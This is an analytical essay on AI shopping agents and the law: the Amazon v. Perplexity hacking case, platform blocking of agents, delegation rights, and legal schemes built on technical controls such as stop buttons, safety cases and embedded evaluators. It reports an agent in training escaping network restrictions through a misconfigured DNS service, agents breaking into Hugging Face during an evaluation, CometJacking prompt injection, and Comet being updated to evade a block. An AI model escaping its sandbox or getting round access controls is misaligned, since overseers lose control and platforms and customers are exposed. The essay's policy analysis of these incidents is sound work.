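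For a while Amazon recognised the Assistant anyway and blocked Comet's "digital fingerprint", but Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string afterwards.

Amazon (2025) set out its complaints about security and shopping in a letter that October. For example, it said that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also said that Comet didn't let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way to them.

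In November, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer protected by the law without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Judge Maxine Chesney thought the case was close, but on 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She easily found the required loss because Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to block Comet.

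The order barred the Assistant from the store and, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports, required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, paused the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August, three judges set the order aside.

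### Why the user's computer decided the case

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find printer paper on Amazon.

1. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser follows them, so the next request to Amazon also comes from her computer.

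Smith took the clearest account of this arrangement from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others. According to the brief, "Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's servers."

That mattered because the Supreme Court has read "access" in the anti-hacking law to mean entering a computer system. The law also punishes "whoever" does so, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the court had to decide whether the customer or Perplexity had entered Amazon's system. It decided that the customer had, with the help of a tool. The court held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving pictures of her screen and sending advice. The claim under California's statute failed for the same reason, even though that statute may define access more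 broadly.

Perplexity had compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser. People don't think of Apple as visiting Amazon when a Safari user does, even if Safari fills in her address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while Perplexity's servers decide what the Assistant does next. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon described Perplexity's users as intermediaries between the two companies.

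Amazon is right that Safari doesn't choose the paper when it fills in an address. But the court asked who entered the system, which is a different question from who made the shopping decisions. A shopper who follows a friend's advice over the telephone still enters the shop herself.

Smith's other reason, at least as strong, was the rule of lenity. Because the CFAA is primarily a criminal statute, courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. If Perplexity had violated the statute, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping through an agent.

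*Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016, was the awkward precedent. Power ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users who invited their friends, and it had the invitations sent through Facebook. Power continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable under the CFAA, even though its users, too, had agreed to what it was doing.

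Smith wrote that the Perplexity case differed from the earlier Power case "in several respects" but spelled out only one, that the earlier judges had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on authorisation. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, draws a more practical distinction, that Power's own systems caused messages to go directly onto Facebook, while Perplexity's communications with Amazon passed through the user's machine. This is probably the best way to reconcile the cases, though Smith never quite puts it that way.

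*Meta v. BrandTotal*, a case on the other side, didn't fit either, because Comet's Assistant does more than passively collect data. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users as they browsed normally, and a trial court refused to call this access.

The court decided that the customer was the one gaining access, so it did not rule on whether the access was authorised. The ruling therefore does not establish that a customer's consent overrides a website's refusal. In *Power Ventures*, the court did rule on authorisation, and it held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had objected.

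### Changing the facts

If the result depends on how an agent works, a company can change its legal position by running the software somewhere else. The table applies the court's reasoning to some variations. Only the first row reflects a ruling, which was not a final judgment but a finding about what Amazon was likely to prove.

| Situation | Who accesses Amazon? |
|---|---|
| The Assistant runs on the customer's computer and she tells it to shop on Amazon | The customer |
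| The same agent runs in the developer's cloud and contacts Amazon from there | Undecided, with much more risk for the developer |
| The customer says "order paper towels" and the agent picks Amazon | Undecided, though the request still comes from her computer |
| The agent visits Amazon when nobody has asked it to do anything | Probably the developer |
| The developer places orders through Amazon accounts it manages itself | Probably the developer |

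In the cloud version, the developer's computers request Amazon's pages and log in to the customer's account. Cooley warns that agents carry greater risk if they don't use the customer's machine as a relay. Yet the customer gives the same instruction and receives the same box of paper either way. Amazon may also find the cloud version easier to spot, since its requests come from a data centre. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to prefer the design whose requests look most like an ordinary customer's.

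A court might still side with the cloud developer. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalled a copyright case about Cablevision when he commented on the ruling beneath *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Copyright law and hacking law apply different tests, but the case shows that a company isn't always treated as the one acting just because it owns the machine. Goldman expects courts to look for an "invisible line" past which the developer becomes the one who acts, and he expects inconsistent results and high legal bills.

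In September, Amazon asked for a new hearing before eleven judges. Its petition says that a customer can ask for paper towels without naming a shop, and Perplexity's "reasoning layer" will send the Assistant into Amazon with her stored credentials. Amazon infers that Perplexity chose the shop and the customer did not. This is Amazon's most persuasive example, but it proves less than Amazon wants it to. A customer who sends a colleague out for paper towels has authorised a trip to some shop, and it would be odd to say she had no part in the purchase because he picked the nearest one.

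The argument is stronger when her instruction is less specific. If she tells an agent in January to keep the printer room stocked, and it logs in to Amazon one night in March, she caused that visit even though she knew nothing about it. But if the developer has programmed every copy of the agent to check Amazon's prices overnight for a market report, the agent is not acting on any customer's instruction, even if the requests come from her computer. Smith left this possibility open by declining to decide whether a company might control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains entry.

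The last row resembles an allegation in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Retail Insight Network reported that Amazon's complaint alleges an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", placed orders from November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. If that is right, Perplexity was the account holder and couldn't easily say that the buyer had logged in.

### What Amazon can still do

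On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request for another hearing (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). This left the August ruling in place, but that ruling is narrow. Smith expressly left open tort claims and cases with different facts, and wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, on 21 September, that relies on contract law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could also matter to the hacking claim, because the court's reasoning depends on what those servers do.

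IAPP had argued that the CFAA was never designed for breaches of contractual terms, so a contract claim at least suits the complaint better. The drawback for Amazon is that the people who have most plainly agreed to its terms are its customers. Goldman asks what Perplexity's victory means for them. If the customer is the one who accessed Amazon's site, she may also be the one who broke its rules by using an agent. Amazon would be unwise to sue its customers, but it could close their accounts.

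Amazon can also block agents without suing. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Users who sent Muse shopping saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to. Meta had earlier declined to remove Amazon from Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

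The judges decided in August that Amazon probably couldn't use two hacking statutes to stop Perplexity, but their ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit AI agents. Amazon can still block an agent, though only while it can recognise it. If a developer disguises its software better after each block, the two companies can repeat the cycle indefinitely, and the staff time will cost much more than $5,000.

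### Security or self-preference?

Amazon's first argument for controlling agents' access is safety. If a hostile web page hijacks an agent, the agent can misuse a customer's account, and the shop may have to deal with the fraud. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity cites "CometJacking", an attack that takes over the browser's assistant to steal data (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon also told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself, scrapes account data, and appears to capture and store customers' credentials.

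Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage that lets the agent use them without reading them. Both statements could be true, because keeping a password from the model protects it from prompt injection, but Meta still stores the password to the customer's Amazon account.

The appeal judges found the evidence about Comet weak. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that it had dealt with the risks and that the expert couldn't fully reproduce them. The judges were also unpersuaded by the claim that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, since customers had chosen to use it. This shows that security risks are easier to allege in a letter than to prove, but it doesn't show that shopping agents are safe.

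Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon did launch its own agents in 2025. One of its objections to Muse, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, also sounds more commercial than protective. Those parts may help a customer find what she wants, but they also let Amazon influence what she looks at.

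*Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* argues that large platforms will resist agents for economic reasons, whatever their managers think of the security risks. These platforms earn money by holding and directing people's attention, and an agent shops without looking at the adverts. If people get used to asking the agent first, its developer also replaces the platform as gatekeeper.

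"Compelled" is too strong, because turning customers away is expensive. Suppose a shop makes €3 on each order and another €1 from the adverts a human shopper sees on the way to the checkout. An agent's order is then worth €3. If the shop blocks agents and a share *p* of the affected customers come back to order by hand, it makes 4*p* for each order it blocked. Blocking pays if

4*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.75.

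If 90% come back, the shop gains €0.60 on each blocked order, but if only half do, it loses €1. The figures are invented, but they suggest that blocking is mainly a strategy for shops that customers can't easily do without. A small stationer that blocked every agent would probably just lose sales. The calculation leaves out long-term strategy. A large shop might accept losses now to avoid being reduced to fulfilling orders for Meta's assistant.

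Some agent developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, are also large, established companies. A developer could use its agent to steer purchases towards shops that pay the developer, and customers might find that as hard to detect as a shop's own favouritism.

Chan had seen no clear evidence of neutrality problems, but Amazon's blocks are now a plausible example. The best evidence would be how Amazon treated a rival's agent that identified itself, passed a security test and kept credentials safe. If Amazon refused that agent but let its own do the same things, security would not explain the refusal. The evidence so far is mixed. Amazon says it wants agents to operate openly, but it asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse entirely, a request that no improvement to Muse would satisfy.

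### A right to send an agent

One response is to give users the right to act online through agents and require platforms to respect it. Between them, *Delegation Rights* and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* propose that users should have this right, that agents should carry common credentials, and that platforms should disclose their restrictions.

At present, the supplier can refuse the office manager's agent just because it is an agent. Under a right to delegate, if she may order paper from the supplier, her agent could do so for her unless the supplier had an acceptable reason to object. The agent would have no more permissions than she does, so if the supplier limits each customer to five boxes, she couldn't use an agent to buy fifty.

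Common credentials could build on the delegation tokens that South and colleagues designed. With them, a small shop wouldn't need a separate arrangement with every developer, and it would have much less excuse for treating every agent as a possible intruder.

By themselves, however, common credentials would make it easier to exclude agents. Amazon wanted a truthful user-agent string from Comet so that it could block the Assistant, which gave Perplexity an obvious reason not to supply one. Developers will be slow to label their agents honestly if the labels get the agents blocked, so a duty to identify agents needs to come with some limit on refusing them just for being agents.

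A duty to disclose restrictions is meant to expose unfair limits. A useful disclosure would state which actions are forbidden, why, and whether the platform's own agent must follow the same rule. Just telling users that the store forbids agents would add little, since Amazon's notice to Muse's users already does that. Platforms would need some exceptions. For example, if a shop published the exact order value that triggers a fraud check, fraudsters would place orders just below it.

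Somebody would also have to issue the credentials. If the largest platforms controlled the issuer, they could keep out a rival before it reached their websites. An independent issuer would avoid that problem, but a two-person developer might still struggle with the cost of certification. A legal duty to admit agents makes most sense for platforms that people can't easily avoid. The case is weaker for a stationer, because the office manager whose agent is refused can buy from another one.

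### Is the user's consent enough?

The simplest rule would let customers use an agent on any account they may use themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the August ruling on roughly this ground. Its lawyer Jake Karr said that computer crime laws shouldn't penalise "tools that automate a user's access to their own information". He also called the decision a win for journalism and research into how platforms shape public discussion. Platforms may have their own reasons to prevent such work.

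The best objection is that a user's consent covers only that user. Goldman mentions a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software, as he understands it, ticket brokers used to buy scarce seats quickly, including seats for Hannah Montana concerts. RMG relayed the brokers' requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. The brokers had consented to the software, but Ticketmaster and the children who wanted to see the concerts had not. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Agents would let everybody buy tickets this way, and seats would go to whoever had the fastest agent.

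Letting the website's owner decide instead raises an equally serious objection. Owners need the power to keep out attackers, but, as Goldman says, they will claim more power than they need. If every website could legally enforce its ban on agents, a person might have to read the terms of each site her agent visited to avoid a lawsuit. Amazon's comparison with restaurants and delivery apps doesn't quite answer this objection. A restaurant can decline to appear in an app, but it would be strange for it to forbid a regular customer to send her assistant to collect lunch.

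The user's consent should therefore settle whose authority an agent has, but not how it may behave. When an agent buys one box of paper from the office manager's own account, it affects the shop much as her own purchase would, and a shop that refuses the order should have to give a reason. A thousand requests a minute for concert tickets affect everyone in the queue, so Ticketmaster should be free to limit them whether they come from an agent or from people. The difficult cases lie in between, such as an agent that checks a shop's entire catalogue every hour to save its user €2. The user has consented and the shop bears a real cost, but if the shop lets its own agent do the same, it will have trouble arguing that the cost is unacceptable.

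## Laws that require or rely on technical controls

Amazon can change how it detects agents overnight, while a court usually rules on what the software did months ago. A legislature has another option. It can require a control, such as a stop button or a stated reason for every refusal, and leave engineers to build it. This is what Lessig called regulating indirectly through code. Governments and companies are trying or proposing four versions of it for AI:

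- A law requires a function and leaves the design to companies.
- A law sets a general duty and points to a technical standard for the details.
- Insurers, buyers or the law itself reward companies that have certified controls.
- Officials or outside assessors gain access to a company's controls, or power over them.

AI companies already do some of these things without being legally required to, so in several cases we can ask what a legal requirement would add.

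### How fast is a stop button?

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as AI agents used in hiring, to have a stop button or something similar. The Act doesn't specify how quickly the button must work or which part of the system it must stop. A developer could put the button on the user's screen, in the agent runtime, or on the servers that run the model.

OpenAI has placed the controls for its own research on the servers. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and that can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese press account, explains that the halt works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the servers store the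 result of each permission check for a short time before checking again. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task exploited a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job. If they spent most of that time working out what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

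A law that only required a stop function would have changed nothing that day, because OpenAI could stop the job and eventually did. A more useful law would measure response time from the first alert, require each company to give a named person on duty the authority to halt a job, and make companies rehearse doing so. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI couldn't drop these measures when they became inconvenient.

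Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so even if it worked perfectly, it wouldn't stop the office manager's purchasing agent. It also halts only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started on somebody else's computer can keep running.

### Waiting for a standard

European law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which recognised standards bodies write to support a particular law. The AI Act does this for requirements such as accuracy, and it presumes that developers who follow the standards meet the requirements those standards cover.

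This arrangement spares legislators from writing detailed technical requirements, but it also makes the law depend on a committee's timetable. Late standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Even if no one stalls on purpose, a company that sits on the committee and isn't ready for the new duties loses nothing when the work overruns, while a job applicant who would have benefited from them has to wait.

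Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's part in writing standards could also weaken the limits on agents. They see a deeper problem in the Act's assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Suppose a developer tests its hiring agent against the official standard in January, and in March a customer connects it to a new service that checks applicants' social media. The January results are now little help in judging how the agent ranks people. A standard for agents would have to specify how to perform the first test and which changes require a new one.

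### What a certificate is worth

A certificate can influence companies even if no law requires it. AIUC-1, the private certification standard for agents, sets what Joshi and colleagues call auditable control objectives rather than a design. An auditor could therefore accept a policy engine, a sandbox or both, as long as the company could show that it prevented unauthorised actions.

The reward for certification might come from a corporate customer that buys only certified agents, or from an insurer. Suppose an insurer expects to pay out €10,000 a year on an uncertified purchasing agent and €6,000 on a certified one. It can offer a discount of up to €4,000, and a firm that can get certified for €3,000 will do so without being ordered to.

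An insurer counts only the losses it would have to cover. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the insurer may have to pay. If a hiring agent unfairly rejects an applicant who never finds out and so never sues, the insurer pays nothing, so it has no reason to offer a discount for preventing this. Certification backed by insurance therefore works best where the law already makes somebody liable. If legislators want insurers to reward companies for preventing discrimination, they first have to make discrimination expensive for those companies.

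The audit behind the certificate also has to test whether the controls work. An auditor who confirms that a policy engine exists, but doesn't look at its rules, could certify a firm whose engine lets an agent split a €900 order into five. To catch such failures, the auditor could give the agent forbidden tasks and see whether it can complete them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests its own sandboxes in a similar way: it continually has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through the barriers around them.

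### A safety case needs somebody who can reject it

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk of an activity is acceptable. A safety case is made before the activity starts, whereas a stop button is used after a problem has begun. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback). OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are harder to make rigorous for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

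OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold release. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

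All of these people belong to OpenAI or its foundation. A legal duty could add an outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval, and a penalty for leaving out unfavourable evidence. The penalty matters because a company writing its own safety case chooses what goes into it, and the reviewer needs to see a failed sandbox test even if three others passed.

Existing law covers little of this. OpenAI distinguishes its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets its duties under California law and the EU's Code of Practice, from internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The framework's risk process applies to models OpenAI has released. It applies to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal evaluation, and the agent that got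 around the internet restrictions in September was still in training. A duty to make a safety case would add the most before release, when a model has no customers who could complain.

### Assessors inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily given six staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

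The comparison describes the daily work well but the power less well. A bank examiner works for a public authority, which can order the bank to fix anything alarming the examiner finds, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR can publish a report, which may embarrass Anthropic into acting, but it can't stop a training run.

OpenAI's experience shows that a company can promise evaluators broad access and then agree to less. After Anthropic pledged to give evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, each of which works within an agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments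 under the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. These first agreements could still lead to fuller access.

This is mixed evidence for what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that good practices spread through something like market forces. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI did follow Anthropic within weeks, which supports the theory, but it adopted a weaker version, and no outsider could require the original one.

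A legal duty would set the minimum access assessors get and protect them from dismissal when they find a problem. It could also specify who chooses and pays them, since an assessor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to soften its criticism. But a law would be less flexible. METR and Anthropic can quickly change their arrangement if it isn't working, whereas a statute that listed every document an assessor may see would soon be out of date.

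### Who could block a model?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's deployment. In Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests, in a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft.

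Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the tests to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government stop or discourage the release of a model that had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, but it also warns against making this power too broad. Governments and industry would set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they had funding and access to the models. Quartz (2026) adds that companies would face fines tied to their global revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations, and that state AI laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

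The bill Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker in several respects. Politico published it on 16 October, and The Next Web described its contents in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

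In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government would be able to block risky training as well as releases. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

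The agents in the July break-in were in an internal evaluation, so the June plan's power over deployment would not have applied. The October bill would have required the government to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, which is difficult when nobody has been hurt. The November plan comes closest to covering the break-in because it applies to a company's internal work before release, but legislators would have to make sure that "training" included evaluations like the one in July.

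Requiring a court's approval can be reasonable, because officials may be wrong or vindictive and a company should be able to challenge an order that could cost it billions. But a judge may need weeks to understand the case, while thousands of agents can act within an hour. A legislature could instead let officials order a short halt on evidence of serious risk and require them to justify it to a court within a few days. If the officials were wrong, the company would lose some time but not the whole project.

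Every version also needs institutions that don't yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work, including definitions of thresholds and bodies able to assess models, has yet to be built, and that much of this work falls to policymakers. Anthropic's plans need the same things, and an unclear threshold does more damage under them because it can stop a product.

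Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. This is a good reason for others to write the thresholds, but a weak argument against giving officials a power they could use against Anthropic.

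These plans would do little for the office manager because they concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Her purchasing agent can waste €10,000 without triggering any of the four tests.

### Tying an agent to somebody who can be sued

Frontier model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to find, but a supplier that receives an online order from an unfamiliar agent may not know whom to contact. A runtime platform can identify the program and confirm that it has permission to use a payment card. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this still leaves a "legal attribution gap", because identifying a program doesn't establish which person or company is legally responsible for it, or who owns the rights to what it produces.

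The paper's remedy is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026. With the office manager's agent, it might work like this:

1. Her firm enters the agent in an independent registry, which ties it to the firm as the legally responsible party.
2. The firm attaches a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with a counterpart that software can apply. It might authorise the agent to buy office supplies for up to €400.
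3. The agent proposes an order, and software evaluates it against the instrument before it goes out.
4. A "legal context clause" brings the relevant legislation and court decisions into the evaluation, as they stand at that moment.
5. If the firm revokes the agent's authority, the agent can no longer act for it under the scheme. The paper calls this a legal kill switch.

The legal context clause is the most ambitious part. Suppose a country bans online sales of a cleaning solvent to unlicensed buyers on Monday. An ordinary policy engine would keep allowing those sales until someone at the firm edits its rules. Under AULA, the engine would check an order placed on Tuesday against the law in force that day. But someone still has to translate the ban into a form that software can apply, and an error in that translation may cause every registered agent in the country to make the same mistake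 at once.

*Law at the Speed of AI* also connects the registry with insurance. The paper argues that if legislators made companies strictly liable for their agents without giving them a way to manage the risk, the size of the potential liability would discourage companies from using agents at all. The connection with insurance is plausible because an insurer can price a policy more easily if it knows which agents the policy covers and what each one may do.

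The paper also claims that any legal or economic system that includes autonomous machines first needs infrastructure of this kind. That claim is much less convincing, partly because of two cases the paper cites. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a court in California let a claim proceed that a company supplying AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. Neither decision depended on a registry. However, both claimants knew which company to pursue, and a registry would be most useful to people who don't.

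AULA is also still a design. The paper's open questions include who would govern the registry, what attacks it must withstand, what legislation it needs and whether it works in practice. The paper also lists participants outside the framework as a limitation, which is serious because people who intend to cause harm are the least likely to register.

### Box-ticking and frozen designs

Laws that rely on companies' own controls can reward paperwork. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements. They used 65 weighted criteria to assess what each framework commits its company to do. The content of these commitments matters because a law that holds companies to their own promises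 gives them a reason to promise less. It is much harder for a company to break a promise to "respond appropriately" than a promise to halt a model within 35 seconds.

Legislators can reduce this problem by writing the minimum into the law, but a detailed minimum may become outdated. If Congress had passed a law in June 2026 requiring AI companies to isolate their most capable models in sandboxes, the law would have required the control that failed in July. OpenAI concluded from the break-in that isolation alone can't contain such models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now combines isolation with other safeguards and monitors almost all use of its frontier models, including all internal use that involves tools.

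Monitoring requirements may also become outdated. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. A law requiring companies to read models' reasoning would be much less useful if later models stopped writing down such intentions.

A law that requires a result, such as "detect an escape and halt the model within ten minutes", doesn't tie companies to one design. The time limit still needs updating, because ten minutes may be far too long for next year's models. An agency could change the limit more easily than a legislature could, if it had staff who understood what it meant.

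### Large firms and small ones

Compliance costs that don't depend on a company's size favour big companies. If an annual audit of an agent costs €40,000, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that takes in €80 million a year, but 10% for a start-up that takes in €400,000. The start-up may decide to sell something other than agents. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

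The objection that technical requirements burden small companies is weaker against rules that apply only to developers of the most advanced models. Those developers can afford an audit, and a start-up that builds a purchasing agent on another company's model would have no new duties. The objection is stronger against certification, because a corporate buyer that requires AIUC-1 will probably require it of every supplier, regardless of size.

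Small firms could use a large platform's certified controls instead of building their own. This would cost less, and the controls might well be better. But the firms would depend on a platform that may sell a rival agent, and if the platform changed its terms, they could lose both their spending limits and their certificates.

### Watching agents means watching people

A log of everything an agent does for the office manager also records her work. If she uses a personal agent at home, its log may record her medicines, her debts and the name of her divorce lawyer. A registry that made every agent traceable would make it easier to find the owner of a fraudulent agent, but also to find everyone who sent an agent to a particular clinic's website.

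OpenAI already looks for misuse by combining information from several accounts, as 日本時事新聞 describes. This can expose an attacker who spreads a job over ten accounts so that none looks suspicious on its own. If a law required such monitoring, customers couldn't avoid it by switching companies, and officials would be tempted to ask for the results.

The risk to privacy depends heavily on whom the company is watching. When OpenAI monitors a research model during training, it mostly reads the model's output on tasks that OpenAI set. A law could require very close monitoring of such models with little harm to the public. For ordinary customers, the law could require firms to keep their own logs and hand over particular entries when a court or regulator shows a reason. This would sometimes slow investigators down, but that seems an acceptable trade-off for not keeping everybody's purchases in one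 place.

### Matching the control to the harm

A law adds most to a platform control when the platform's operator could prevent a harm but has no reason to, or is causing the harm itself. When a platform shuts out rival agents, for instance, better engineering by the platform may only make the exclusion more effective. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose that platforms should restrict agents only to address concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. A regulator could apply that test by asking why a platform's own agent may do what a rival's may not.

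An agent that runs outside any platform is the hardest case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require developers, deployers, users and "inference providers", the services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. A duty on hosting services could constrain a criminal who rents computers to run a downloaded model, but not one who runs it at home. *Law at the Speed of AI* also cites research by Anthropic from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without a data centre. When no hosting service is involved, the remaining controls are those of the bank, shop or hospital whose systems the agent tries to enter.

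| Harm | Platform control alone | Public rule alone | Law joined to a technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A mistaken payment** | A spending limit caps the loss, but a wrong payment below the limit goes through | A court may award compensation, unless a contract rules it out or the party at fault can't pay | A duty to make every firm choose a limit, and to keep a log that shows what the user saw |
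| **Collective discrimination** | A monitor can detect it if the operator measures results by group | Equality law may forbid it, but applicants can rarely see the pattern | A duty to measure results by group and show them to a regulator |
| **Exclusion of rival agents** | The platform's own controls cause it | A regulator or court can order access, often slowly | Common credentials for agents, with a duty to apply the same test to the platform's own agent |
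| **An agent outside any platform** | Only the defences of the websites and networks it tries to use | Prosecution, if the police can find the operator | Security duties on hosting services, which don't reach a private computer |
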